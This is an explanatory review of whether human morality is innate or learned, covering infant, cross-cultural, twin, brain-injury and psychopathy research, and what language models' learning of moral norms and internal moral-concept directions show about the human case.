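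Older children also think explicitly about what is allowed and required. Heyes calls this ability a "cognitive gadget", a specialised mental skill that people build in childhood through contact with others who already have it. Reading, for example, is too recent for people to have evolved specifically to do it, yet literate societies pass it on reliably. On her account, children build moral reasoning from general reasoning and an understanding of other minds, mostly through conversation, and get both the norms and the ability to think about them from their culture.

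In support, she cites a study in which children in China began at age three to help those who had helped others, while children in Germany began at five. The quality of 10- to 15-year-olds' conversations with parents and peers about moral questions predicted their later moral development. This second finding is weaker evidence for culture than it appears, because parents who talk well about right and wrong also pass on their genes.

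Other experiments cast doubt on a special mechanism for detecting norms. Researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that members of a group commonly listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some said this was "not allowed". A mechanism designed to detect rules should not confuse what is common with what is required, but a general learner that tracks how often things happen could easily do so. Westra and Andrews (2023) broadly accept Heyes's criticism of nativism and find her alternative plausible, but think that a wider range of processes contributes to the psychology of norms.

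Heyes was less confident in an earlier article, *Is morality a gadget?* (2019), having spent about a year on the research without finding an answer. One obstacle was that psychologists rarely distinguished learning *about* other people from learning *from* them. A child can learn to recognise faces by looking at people who are bad at recognising faces, but can't learn to read from people who are illiterate. Only learning from others passes a competence down the generations. This can happen without deliberate teaching, because adults constantly reveal their values through winces, smiles and casual remarks.

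The philosopher Kim Sterelny puts more emphasis on the child's surroundings. He compares growing up to an apprenticeship, in which experts let novices watch, give them manageable tasks and correct their mistakes. Adults likewise make norms easy to learn by telling stories with obvious villains, setting up games with rules, making siblings take turns and commenting on everyone's behaviour. If he is right, earlier generations have enriched the child's experience, and a nativist who counts only explicit lessons will underestimate how rich it is. In a study Heyes mentions that is consistent with this view, parents discussed a picture book with their four-year-olds. They brought up fairness more often when explaining why children should help members of their own group than when explaining why they should help outsiders, probably without noticing. Children of that age feel more obliged to help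 their own group, and they may learn this partly from such conversations.

### Learning rules from examples

A rich learning environment doesn't explain how children learn to distinguish means from side effects, because adults can't teach a distinction they can't state. In *Rational Rules*, the philosopher Shaun Nichols offers a statistical explanation. According to May (2023) in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, Nichols thinks conditioning alone can't account for the character of moral judgments. Parents mostly tell children what the rules are, and children must then work out what each rule covers.

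They can do so with the "size principle", which Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, borrow from research on how people learn words. If several rules fit the examples and one lies inside another, the smallest is the most probable. Suppose a girl is trying to work out a household rule about other people's belongings, and considers two versions:

- The narrow rule forbids damaging things. It covers 4 kinds of act, such as tearing a book or breaking a toy.
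- The broad rule forbids letting things get damaged. It covers those 4 kinds and 8 more, such as leaving a book out in the rain, which makes 12.

Over a few weeks she sees adults object to five violations, and all five are cases of someone actively damaging something. Both rules forbid all five. But if the broad rule were correct, and adults objected equally often to each kind of act it covers, only 4 in 12 objections would concern active damage. Five in a row would be quite a coincidence. The probability of any particular sequence of five violations is (1/4)^5 under the narrow rule and (1/12)^5 under the broad one. Dividing the first by the second gives

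(12/4)^5 = 3^5 = 243.

The examples therefore favour the narrow rule by 243 to 1. If she started out thinking the two rules equally likely, she should now be 243/244, or about 99.6%, confident in the narrow one. Because none of the examples involve letting damage happen, she has inferred, without anyone telling her, that the rule doesn't cover it.

Nichols explains the distinction between means and side effects in the same way. The harms that people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee, so a child who sees adults object only to intended harms should infer that the rule forbids only those. This is a reply to the claim that children's experience contains too little information for them to learn such rules.

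The calculation depends on how adults choose what to object to. Suppose they overlook most of the damage that people allow, so that 80% of their objections would be to damage that people cause, even if the adults were teaching the broad rule. Five such objections would then favour the narrow rule by only (1/0.8)^5, or about 3 to 1. So Nichols needs evidence about what children hear. According to May, recorded conversations suggest that adults mostly tell children what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. May also notes that many ordinary wrongs are omissions, such as failing to repay a debt or forgetting a birthday, so children must learn many broad rules too.

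Adults infer narrow rules from even less evidence. In earlier experiments described in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017), people saw a single example of someone breaking a rule by deliberately causing an outcome, and inferred that the rule forbade causing the outcome but not allowing it to happen. In the household example, one violation would favour the narrow rule by only 3 to 1, so people seem to expect narrow rules beforehand. That expectation could be innate, but Ayars and Nichols propose that people learn it because most of the rules they have met were narrow. To test this, they taught some participants several made-up rules that also forbade allowing an outcome, and these participants became more likely to interpret a new rule broadly. The expectation therefore responds to experience, though it might still have an innate starting point.

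Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, asked how people decide whether a rule applies to everyone or only to one group. They showed adults and children violations of an unfamiliar rule by members of unfamiliar groups. The adults and the seven- and eight-year-olds adjusted their conclusions to the statistical evidence, while five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone whatever the evidence. Partington and colleagues conclude that people don't need a tribal bias to learn norms that favour a group. The younger children's answers suggest that this statistical skill takes time to develop, which makes it harder to argue that the skill explains the moral distinctions children make at three.

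A nativist can accept all these results and still ask where the candidate rules came from. The size principle only ranks rules the learner is already considering. By itself, it would also favor rules that cover too few acts. If the five violations had all involved tearing or breaking, a rule against just those two kinds of act would be favored over the narrow rule by (4/2)^5, or 32 to 1. The girl doesn't draw that conclusion, so something must make "don't damage things" a more natural candidate than "don't tear or break things". She also needs the concepts of doing, allowing and intending before she can form the rules. Heyes notes that Nichols's account assumes a rich genetic inheritance, including the concepts of agent, intention and cause.

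This rejoinder refutes the idea that a blank mind could learn morality, but it gives less support to moral nativism. Children need the same concepts to predict what people will do next, and they face the same problem when learning words, where they somehow conclude that "dog" doesn't just mean the three dogs they have met. A nativist would have to show that some candidate rules come easily to children only in moral learning. Fu (2023), in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, agrees with Nichols that people learn morality through general processes, but denies that these processes follow the laws of probability, which Nichols's model requires them to do.

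### What these accounts imply about stability

If the empiricists are right, human values last as long as emotions, teaching and institutions keep reproducing them. Those values could still be very stable, because most adults spend their lives among people who reward, teach and enforce much the same things.

Heyes accepts that her account makes moral behaviour less secure than nativists suppose. General reward learning does not protect any set of norms. It will support whatever is common and has recently worked out well, even if that harms the wider society. Emotional reactions can change quickly too. In one experiment Heyes describes, people saw someone smile while they themselves were grimacing, or grimace while they themselves were smiling, just 16 times. Afterward they were more likely than other people to grimace at a smile and smile at a grimace.

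Learned behaviour can also persist. Animals often keep doing something long after it stops being rewarded, especially if the rewards were occasional. A father who praises his daughter for sharing toys won't always be there to see it, so his praise is occasional too, and her habit may outlast it. Her playmates' pleasure can also become rewarding in itself, and other adults will probably praise her too.

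Innate preparation may not add much to this persistence. Heyes cites a review which found that the fear of snakes, though easy to learn, fades at the same rate as other learned fears. Early researchers had thought it was also hard to lose. Values could differ from fears in this respect.

Nichols's learner should change its mind when the evidence changes. Even if the girl were 99.6% sure of the narrow rule, she would have to abandon it the first time an adult scolded someone for leaving a book in the rain, unless she thought the adult was mistaken. People sometimes change their moral views without such evidence. May discusses the rapid change in American attitudes toward gay people across age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations. He doubts that authorities simply taught people a broader rule. Many people had a child or friend who came out, and found that they couldn't accept that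 person while condemning other gay people. Prinz's emotions about emotions could also change someone's attitude, since a person raised to disapprove of homosexuality may come to feel guilty about the disapproval.

Institutions matter most on Heyes's account, because they sustain both norms and the ability to think about them. A society that stopped discussing right and wrong with its children could lose some of that ability within a generation, even if the children had the same genes and emotions as their parents.

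## What do infants, cultures, twins and patients show?

If part of morality is unlearned, babies might show signs of it before anyone could have taught them. Psychologists look for these signs by showing babies short scenes in which one character treats another well or badly.

### Helpers and hinderers

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants aged six and ten months a character with large eyes that tried to climb a steep hill and kept sliding back. In some scenes a helper pushed it to the top, and in others a hinderer pushed it to the bottom. Once the infants had lost interest in the scenes, an experimenter offered them the helper and the hinderer. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Infants also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral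 character to the hinderer.

Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top of the hill, which babies might simply enjoy watching. In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012), they changed when the bouncing happened, and infants tended to choose whichever character had appeared with it, even the hinderer. Hamlin replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (2015) that infants also need to see what the climber wants. In Scarf's version, the climber's eyes didn't stay fixed on the top of the hill. Hamlin's new experiments set gaze against bouncing, and the climber's gaze toward its goal drove infants' preference for the helper.

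That argument assumed that infants prefer helpers. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) took detailed advice from Hamlin on procedure. They tested 32 infants with animated videos, and exactly half reached for the helper.

ManyBabies, a project in which many laboratories run the same infant experiment, later ran a much larger test. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports results from 567 of the 1,018 infants, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, whom 37 laboratories on five continents tested. Only 49.34% chose the helper. In a control version, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. The two figures did not differ reliably from 50% or from each other.

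In 2007, 26 of 28 infants (93%) chose the helper. The ManyBabies sample was large enough that chance should shift its result by only about five percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the difference. The project excluded 44% of the infants it tested, but that seems unlikely to have hidden a preference as strong as the original one. The ManyBabies researchers concluded that the effect in the hill drama is weaker than people thought, develops later or doesn't exist.

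Results from other dramas have held up better. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) showed infants a puppet bear that kept dropping its ball. One rabbit rolled the ball back and another ran off with it. When both rabbits then appeared on screen, 22 of 24 infants looked longer at the helpful one. The average looking times were 10.1 seconds for the helpful rabbit and 6.6 for the other, a large effect of about one standard deviation (d = 0.98). Woo and colleagues add that pooled estimates show an overall preference for helpful characters even when they include the failed replications.

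However, a single inconsistent act was enough to disrupt the preference. In the next experiment, one rabbit behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite once, while the other never changed. Only 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the more helpful rabbit, and the researchers' statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether there was a preference. When the odd act came first instead of last, the researchers found no preference. An adult would easily prefer someone who returned the ball four times out of five to someone who always stole it.

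It is also unclear what a long look means. Woo and colleagues interpreted a longer look at one of the two rabbits as liking, but they would have interpreted a longer look at a rabbit's change of behaviour as surprise. Both interpretations are standard in infant research. Even if the infants did like the helper, they may have concluded that this rabbit cares about this bear, rather than that it is a good rabbit. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) discusses this possibility.

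### Five-day-old babies

Eleven-month-olds have had most of a year to learn that helpful people are pleasant to be around. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (2025), Geraci, Surian and colleagues tested babies about five days old in a hospital in Sicily. Each baby sat on a parent's lap and saw two side-by-side looping animations of plain grey balls.

In the first experiment, one animation showed a ball approaching another ball, and the other showed a ball approaching and then backing away. Over two one-minute trials, 18 babies looked at the approach for an average of 44.5 seconds and at the avoidance for 25.1. In the second experiment, a ball twice moved partway up a simplified hill and slipped back, and then another ball pushed it either to the top or to the bottom. A new group of 18 babies watched the helping for 45.6 seconds and the hindering for 30.1. When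 the researchers repeated this experiment with 18 more babies, the figures were 45.2 and 28.2.

In each of the three groups, 14 of the 18 babies looked longer at the friendlier scene. Eighteen coin tosses would split at least that unevenly only about 3% of the time. The published effect sizes (d = 0.88, 1.53 and 1.31) are not all on the same scale. Dividing the average difference in looking time by the standard deviation of the babies' individual differences gives about 0.85, 0.88 and 0.82, so the effect was about the same size in each group.

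These babies had little opportunity to learn the preference. In *Kindness counts*, UBC's announcement of the study, Hamlin points out that babies this young sleep most of the time and see poorly at a distance. They can learn tastes and sounds in the womb, but not what helping looks like.

It is less clear what they preferred. In the control versions, the ball that received the action never moved by itself, so it seemed to be an object. Babies had no overall preference between these scenes, which Geraci and colleagues take as evidence that they weren't responding to low-level features of the animations. Yet during the first minute of the hill control, babies looked longer at the object being pushed down the hill than up it (22.8 seconds versus 12.9). That scene had nobody to hinder, so something about the motion must have attracted them, unless the result was a fluke.

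Besides removing the appearance of a goal, the control also removed another difference between the scenes. In the helping scene, a ball moves upward and then another pushes it the same way, whereas in the hindering scene their movements conflict. A baby who liked to see movements agree would look longer at the helping scene, but would have no such reason to prefer either scene in the control. Geraci and colleagues accept that newborns may be responding to this agreement and not to anything moral. They had planned to repeat the control as well, but the lead researcher moved to another university and lost access to newborns. All the babies were white and Italian, so nobody knows how widely the result holds.

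Geraci and colleagues also cite experiments on newly hatched chicks that had seen nothing relevant before the test. The chicks preferred looking at chickens that were face to face rather than back to back, and may have avoided an aggressor more than its victim. These results make it more believable that humans have unlearned social preferences, but they also suggest that an animal can have such preferences without morality.

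A longer look is therefore evidence that newborns can distinguish two kinds of interaction and are drawn to one of them. To show that newborns make moral judgments, researchers would need evidence that they think the hinderer did something it *shouldn't* have done. *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* (2025) reviews the case for innate principles of fairness, harm avoidance, loyalty and authority. It also quotes the psychologist Susan Carey, who lists justice, along with electrons, among the things evolution gave us no special means of detecting.

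### Rules that societies share

Comparing cultures is another way to search for innate content. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. It searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies for seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. It sampled societies, from six regions of the world, that were unlikely to have borrowed their morals from each other.

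Vridar's *universals of morality without god* (2024) quotes totals from a book by Whitehouse. The researchers found 962 moral judgments of these behaviours in 3,460 paragraphs, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from a remote Micronesian island where people admired those who stole openly. According to ScienceAlert, most of the behaviours appeared in most of the societies, and about equally often in every region.

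The agreement is impressive, but it concerns only whether people approve of a behaviour when an anthropologist mentions it. Societies that all praise bravery may disagree about whom to be brave against. The Ilongot, who honoured headhunting, could count as valuing both courage and loyalty to the group. The study also provides little evidence about conflicts between two of the rules, such as when a man must choose between helping his brother and dealing fairly with a stranger, though many moral disagreements are of this kind.

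Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions*, looked for differences between societies. They told people in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones about someone who did something wrong, on purpose or not, and asked how bad it was. The small-scale societies included hunter-gatherers, herders and small farmers. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that every society took intentions and circumstances into account, but the two Western societies gave them more weight. In some cases, intentions made no difference.

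This matters for Mikhail's moral grammar, in which people work out what an agent intended before they judge the act. If some people condemn an accident as harshly as a deliberate act, they either skip that step or ignore its result. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the Western emphasis on intentions may be a fairly recent cultural norm, not an inherent feature of moral judgment. They also found differences of degree, which don't closely resemble the limited set of options predicted by a theory of parameters.

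People may understand intentions well even where they seem to ignore them. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) describes how people in Madagascar think about incest. They believe that a couple who don't know they are related can still bring disaster on everyone, including the innocent, and that the whole community has to repair the damage. Yet they understand the role of intentions in other wrongdoing, and even in incest they distinguish those who knew from those who didn't. Astuti and Bloch conclude that people are thinking both about who is to blame and about what incest does to the order of society. A researcher who asks only how bad the act was could miss what people think about blame.

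Western societies also have rules that disregard intentions. A shopkeeper may have to pay a fine for selling alcohol to a teenager who looked 25. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021) argues that people everywhere judge by actions and outcomes alone in some contexts. Cultures may therefore differ mainly in the contexts in which they do this.

Neither study strongly favours either side. A nativist can say that evolution prepared people to value cooperation and to notice intentions, while culture decides how much each counts. An empiricist can reply, as Prinz does, that societies with similar problems arrive at similar rules. Curry and colleagues call morality a collection of "biological and cultural solutions", which is compatible with both explanations. Evidence that children learn some rules more easily than others, as moral foundations theory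 predicts, would support nativism more than any survey of adult societies can.

### Twins and the limits of heritability

Twin studies ask a different question, namely why people in the same society have different values. Identical twins share almost all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together. If identical twins resemble each other more in some trait, genetic differences probably contribute to it. The simplest estimate doubles the gap between the two correlations:

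heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins).

Suppose researchers measure how much people care about loyalty, and the scores correlate at 0.5 for identical twins and 0.3 for fraternal twins. Heritability is then twice the difference, 2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.4, or 40%.

In *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations*, Smith, Alford and colleagues (2017) applied this method to moral foundations theory. They reasoned that if the foundations are innate, people's scores on them should be at least partly heritable and fairly stable over time. In a sample of Australian twins who answered questions twice, about two years apart, the scores changed substantially and showed little evidence of heritability.

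In *Are moral foundations heritable?*, Haidt objected that Smith and colleagues had barely measured the foundations. The usual questionnaire has 30 questions, six for each foundation, and Haidt's group considers 20 the minimum. Smith and colleagues used ten in the first round, including three that Haidt's group had left out of its own questionnaire because they were so poor. Using answers from 28,596 people, Haidt found that the ten questions had an average reliability of 0.53, compared with 0.74 for the full questionnaire. Reliability measures, from 0 to 1, how well the questions for one foundation agree with each other. He argued that with measurements this poor, a change in people's scores doesn't show that their moral foundations have changed.

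Such unreliable measurement lowers heritability estimates. If about half the variation in scores is noise, both twin correlations fall by about half. In the loyalty example, they would drop to 0.25 and 0.15, and the estimated heritability would fall from 40% to 20% even though the genes' influence had not changed.

Measurement noise also makes people look more changeable than they are. The highest expected correlation between two rounds is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The second round's 20-question version has a reliability of 0.71 by Haidt's figures. With a reliability of 0.53 for the first round, even perfectly stable moral foundations would give a correlation of only about √(0.53 × 0.71) = 0.61.

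Smith and colleagues had defended their short version by showing that its scores correlated at between 0.73 and 0.88 with scores from the 20 questions. But the 20 questions included those in the short version. Using columns of random digits, Haidt found that the average of two columns correlated at 0.74 with the average of four that included those two. The lower end of the range is therefore no better than chance, although the upper end is. Haidt has an obvious interest in defending his theory, but his objection seems right. If so, the study provides little evidence either way on whether the foundations are heritable.

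Two later papers did find heritability. *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* (2020) used moral dilemmas instead of questions about the foundations, and found consistent evidence that genetic differences contribute to people's answers. Zakharin and Bates (2022) asked about the foundations again, in two twin studies with 2,020 participants in total. They estimated heritability at 49% for concern with individuals (care and fairness), 66% for concern with the group (loyalty, authority and sanctity), and 40% for a general factor reflecting people's overall level of moral concern.

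Zakharin and Bates also used short questionnaires, but their statistical model estimated what several foundations had in common, which removes some of the noise in each. The results support the two broad groupings better than the five separate foundations. Only some of the foundations showed separate genetic influences. Zakharin and Bates say that the distinction between loyalty and authority, for instance, may be purely learned, or that their studies may have been too small to detect a genetic contribution. The general factor may not be entirely moral. Haidt mentions that some people rate almost everything highly on one part of the foundations questionnaire, and a heritable habit of giving high ratings would look much like heritable moral concern.

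Even a perfect twin study couldn't settle whether morality is innate. Twin studies estimate heritability, the share of the differences between people that comes from genetic differences, so they can't detect innate machinery that everyone shares. If every child were born with the same aversion to hurting playmates, and upbringing then strengthened it in some and weakened it in others, all the variation would come from upbringing. Heritability would be zero even though the aversion was innate. According to universal moral grammar, everyone has the same moral principles, so a finding of zero heritability would not count against it.

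High heritability doesn't show that there is moral machinery, either. Robert Plomin and colleagues reported in 1990 that genetic differences influence how much television young children watch, though humans didn't evolve to watch television. Genes can affect values through temperament, intelligence or the company a person seeks out. A naturally anxious man may value order because disorder upsets him, without having any gene "for" authority. Haidt argues that moral foundations are probably heritable because almost every aspect of personality is. That is a good reason to expect heritability, but it also means that finding it gives no special support to his theory.

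### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

Brain injuries can show what moral development depends on. Most of the relevant patients have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain area above the eyes that helps people use emotion when making decisions.

Adults who suffer such damage often start to behave irresponsibly but still know right from wrong. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested a man whose work and marriage had fallen apart after surgery for a brain tumour, and found that he could still reason normally about moral problems. Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues (2007) gave moral dilemmas to six patients with adult damage to this area. They were unusually willing to approve of directly harming one person to save several, as Frank does when he shoves a man off the footbridge, but most of their other judgments were normal. Emotion may therefore explain part of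 the strong reaction to Frank that the distinction between means and side effects does not.

Brain damage in infancy seems to be worse than damage in adulthood. Steven Anderson, Antoine Bechara and colleagues (1999) described two young adults, one injured in a road accident at 15 months and the other operated on for a tumour at three months. They grew up in stable, educated families with siblings who behaved normally, but both lied and stole, showed little remorse and neglected their own children. Unlike patients injured as adults, they also reasoned about moral problems at a childish level, mainly in terms of avoiding punishment.

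Two patients are weak evidence, but a larger study showed a similar pattern. Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) found that people who suffered brain damage in childhood or adolescence were more likely than others to approve of breaking a moral rule or hurting someone for their own benefit. People who suffered it as adults rejected selfish rule-breaking as firmly as healthy people did.

The area therefore appears to matter more for acquiring moral knowledge than for keeping it. A nativist could argue that early damage destroys a moral faculty before it can develop. But Anderson's two patients also did badly at a gambling game with no moral content, where they kept choosing cards that lost them money in the long run. An inability to learn from punishment would explain both problems, and it might have kept the boy in Prinz's account from ever coming to feel bad about grabbing his sister's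 food.

### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves little guilt or empathy and, often, impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Psychopaths usually have no obvious brain injury. If they lacked moral knowledge as well as moral feeling, this would suggest that people need moral feeling to learn morality.

James Blair (1995) reported that psychopathic offenders failed to distinguish moral rules from conventions. They said that breaking a convention was wrong even if the authorities allowed it, perhaps to show respect for rules. To remove that incentive, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) told offenders in advance how many of the acts on a list people consider wrong regardless of the rules. Overall psychopathy scores then did not predict how well the offenders identified those acts. Julia Marshall and colleagues (2018) pooled the research on psychopathy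 and moral judgment and found only a weak relationship between the two.

Most psychopaths, then, seem to know roughly what other people know about right and wrong, but care less about it. This is a problem for Prinz's view that moral judgments consist of emotions, though he could reply that psychopaths merely repeat what others call wrong. The finding fits better with Hauser and colleagues' idea that people can classify an act before they feel anything about it. But it doesn't show that the classification is innate, since a psychopath could learn it from other people without caring about it.

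The missing concern appears to be partly genetic. Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) studied seven-year-old twins and attributed about two-thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and other children to genes. Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) followed 561 adopted children, who had little or no contact with their biological mothers. Children whose biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour behaved more callously as toddlers, but this inherited risk had much less effect if their adoptive mothers praised and encouraged them a lot.

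So genes affect how readily a child comes to care about others, but they may do so through general emotion. People with psychopathic traits also tend to respond weakly to threats and to other people's fear. A child who isn't troubled by a parent's anger or a playmate's tears will find it harder to learn not to hit. Sensitivity to others' distress, though an emotion and not a principle, is a better candidate for innate moral machinery than sensitivity to threats, because distress is closely tied to harm, one of morality's main subjects.

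### Early institutional care

A child in a poorly staffed orphanage has normal genes but lacks much of the experience that empiricists think morality depends on. These orphanages also deprive children of language, stimulation and individual attention, and the children placed in them may already differ from other children.

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project dealt with the last problem by randomly assigning half of 136 young children in Romanian institutions to foster families and the other half to the usual care. Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues (2015) assessed the children again at about age 12. Those who had started life in institutions showed more callous and unemotional traits than children who had never lived in one. Foster care reduced these traits among the boys but made no clear difference among the girls.

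The benefit to the boys seemed to depend on how their caregivers responded when the boys were upset. This suggests that children need a certain kind of care to develop normal concern for others, as Prinz and Heyes would expect. But the evidence would be stronger if the girls had benefited too, and concern for others is only part of morality.

Nativists can also accommodate the result. Children need to hear language to learn to speak, and Chomsky's followers don't regard this as evidence against innate grammar. An innate capacity for concern might likewise need a responsive adult to develop. But the result does count against any theory that moral concern emerges however a child is treated.

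### The nativism that fits best

The evidence best supports a modest nativism about emotion and attention. Babies probably begin life drawn to some kinds of social interaction more than others. People also inherit a capacity, stronger in some than in others, to be moved by others' distress and approval, and they learn values through it. This resembles the looser sense of "innate" in moral foundations theory, which is "organised in advance of experience", but there isn't good evidence for the theory's five separate foundations. Innate principles such as the doctrine of double effect have much less support, because none of these studies found knowledge of such principles in anyone who hadn't had years to learn them.

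Whether this still counts as moral nativism depends on whether any of the machinery is specific to morality, and none of the evidence so far requires that it is. A liking for harmonious movement, sensitivity to tears and the ability to learn from punishment all have uses outside morality, and an empiricist such as Prinz could accept all of them. But innate moral machinery very probably exists in the broad sense that includes emotions and rewards, which would make the first premise of the argument about AI true in that sense. The innate part seems to be mostly feelings and preferences that make some values easier to acquire. A child who receives too little care, or can't learn from it, may not acquire those values.

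## What does a language model's moral learning show about the human case?

A language model's weights are random before training, so it starts with no moral content. After training, it can explain why plagiarism is dishonest or advise a teacher who has one sweet and six children. If a model can learn this without innate moral machinery, perhaps children don't need such machinery either. Linguists and philosophers are having the same argument about grammar, and have worked out in some detail how much a model's success can prove.

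### The parallel debate about grammar

The philosophers Millière and Buckner distinguish two nativist claims about language in a paper reposted on HackerNoon as *Do AI Models Challenge the Need for Innate Grammar*. The strong claim is that no amount of exposure to language could teach grammar to a learner with no built-in grammatical knowledge. The weaker claim is that the language children actually hear isn't enough on its own to teach them grammar.

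Large language models write almost faultless sentences, which makes the strong claim very hard to defend. They provide much less evidence about the weaker one. Gabe Dupre's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2026) cites an estimate that children hear between two and seven million words a year. Recent models train on tens of trillions of words and word fragments. Even at the higher rate, a child would need about a million years to hear that much.

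Dupre has other reasons for caution. Most language models use the transformer, a design engineers developed to pick up connections between words that are far apart. This design might give models a hidden bias toward human grammar, even though nobody programmed in any rules. A model might also produce the same sentences as a person from different knowledge, and Chomsky's argument is about what people know, not what they say.

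One response is to train small models on about as much language as a child hears. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) does this for four rules that linguists often say come up too rarely for children to learn from experience. For example, English speakers accept "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" but not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?", and parents don't explain why. The researchers removed the sentences that would teach the rules most directly, then checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to the correct sentence in such pairs.

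After only 10 million words, transformers scored between 53% and 78% on the four rules, where guessing would score 50%. But more data didn't always help. The models scored 56% on forming yes/no questions after 10 million words and 54% after 50 million, which is roughly the most that a five-year-old has heard. Children seem to learn most of these rules from less data, though researchers test children differently, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Yang and colleagues also gave models a head start, such as practice on nested brackets or a short memory that gradually lengthens. This improved the models' grammar in general but didn't consistently help with the four rules.

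So a learner can make some progress in language without innate grammar, but children have some advantage that these models lack. That advantage might be specific to language, or it might be a better way of learning, as Sutskever suspects.

Morality could be harder than grammar to learn from the small amount of language a young child hears. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of six months and three years. With more data, the models improved acceptably at grammar but less at word meaning and world knowledge. Moral judgment needs a lot of both. For example, a child has to know that rain damages paper to understand why it's wrong to leave someone's book in the rain.

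### Learning morality from people's writing

Fu argues directly from a language model's abilities that moral norms can be acquired without an innate faculty specific to morality. In conversations with the 2023 version of ChatGPT, Fu found that it could recognise a moral situation, identify the relevant norm and apply it to a new case. These abilities cover much of what Sripada and Stich describe as acquiring and storing norms.

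Models know a great deal about norms. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 settings to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or singing on a bus. They asked Americans to rate how appropriate each scenario was, and asked models to predict the average rating. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the averages than any of the 555 participants' own ratings. Three later models each did better than at least 96% of participants.

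This comparison somewhat favors the models. Participants gave their own opinions, so someone with unusual views would score badly even if they knew what most people think. The models also made some odd mistakes, such as GPT-4.5's prediction of 2.7 out of 9 for reading in church, which people rated at 6.4, perhaps because those people were thinking of prayer books. And most of the scenarios concern manners rather than morals. Still, the study shows that a learner can pick up a lot from text alone about what people find acceptable.

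Language models learn about morality from text that people wrote, so their learning doesn't show that people learn morality the same way. A model that has read enough parenting forums could predict that a toddler will spit out black coffee, even though the model can't taste anything. This isn't evidence that toddlers learn their dislike of bitterness, which is innate. Similarly, if evolution made people averse to hurting children, their novels, laws and arguments would reflect that aversion, and a model could learn about it from them without having anything like it.

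A defender of Fu could reply that children also learn from people who have whatever innate machinery humans have. A child without that machinery might pick up what it produces from parents, as a model does from authors. This is fair, but it makes the argument depend on what children actually experience, and models read far more explicit moral argument than any child encounters. When Fu described the trolley problem, ChatGPT recognised it and brought up the competing ethical theories. A model that has read philosophers on the difference between harming someone as a means and as a side effect has been taught exactly what nativists say children are never taught. ChatGPT had also been trained further on human ratings of its answers.

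Language models therefore show that innate moral principles aren't necessary for learning to make human-like moral judgments. They don't refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, because it is about a child's experience, though Nichols's account already gave some reason to doubt that argument.

### Moral concepts inside models

A model could give the right answers by matching phrases, without any organised moral concepts. Researchers have looked for such concepts in models' internal activity, the lists of numbers a model computes as it reads. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) took the average activity while a model read scenarios about one moral foundation, such as care, and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activity. If that direction captures care, other texts about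 care should produce activity further along it.

They tested this on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven models that had only been pretrained, each of the five foundations had a direction that picked out relevant posts better than chance, though only slightly in the weakest cases. Post-training changed these directions but did not create them. For instance, it made the care direction more distinct in one Llama model and made all five directions less distinct in one Qwen model. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, pushing the model's activity along the foundation's direction raised its score for that foundation on a moral questionnaire, and pushing the other way lowered it.

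Yu and colleagues think their results support the view that morality consists of several distinct concerns rather than a single concern with harm. This conclusion seems too strong, because they chose the five categories and supplied labelled examples of each. A model that understands English well can probably distinguish most categories that people can describe, and might have equally good directions for road safety and kitchen hygiene.

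*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares the directions with each other in small models that had been through pretraining only. It covers six foundations, with liberty as the sixth, and measures similarity by cosine, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.26 for the moral directions, against 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and topic. So the moral concerns are distinct in these models but have something in common. That may be emotional charge rather than morality, since the study didn't test emotional but non-moral sentences for comparison. The similarity appeared within the first few thousand steps of pretraining, and the directions then slowly moved apart.

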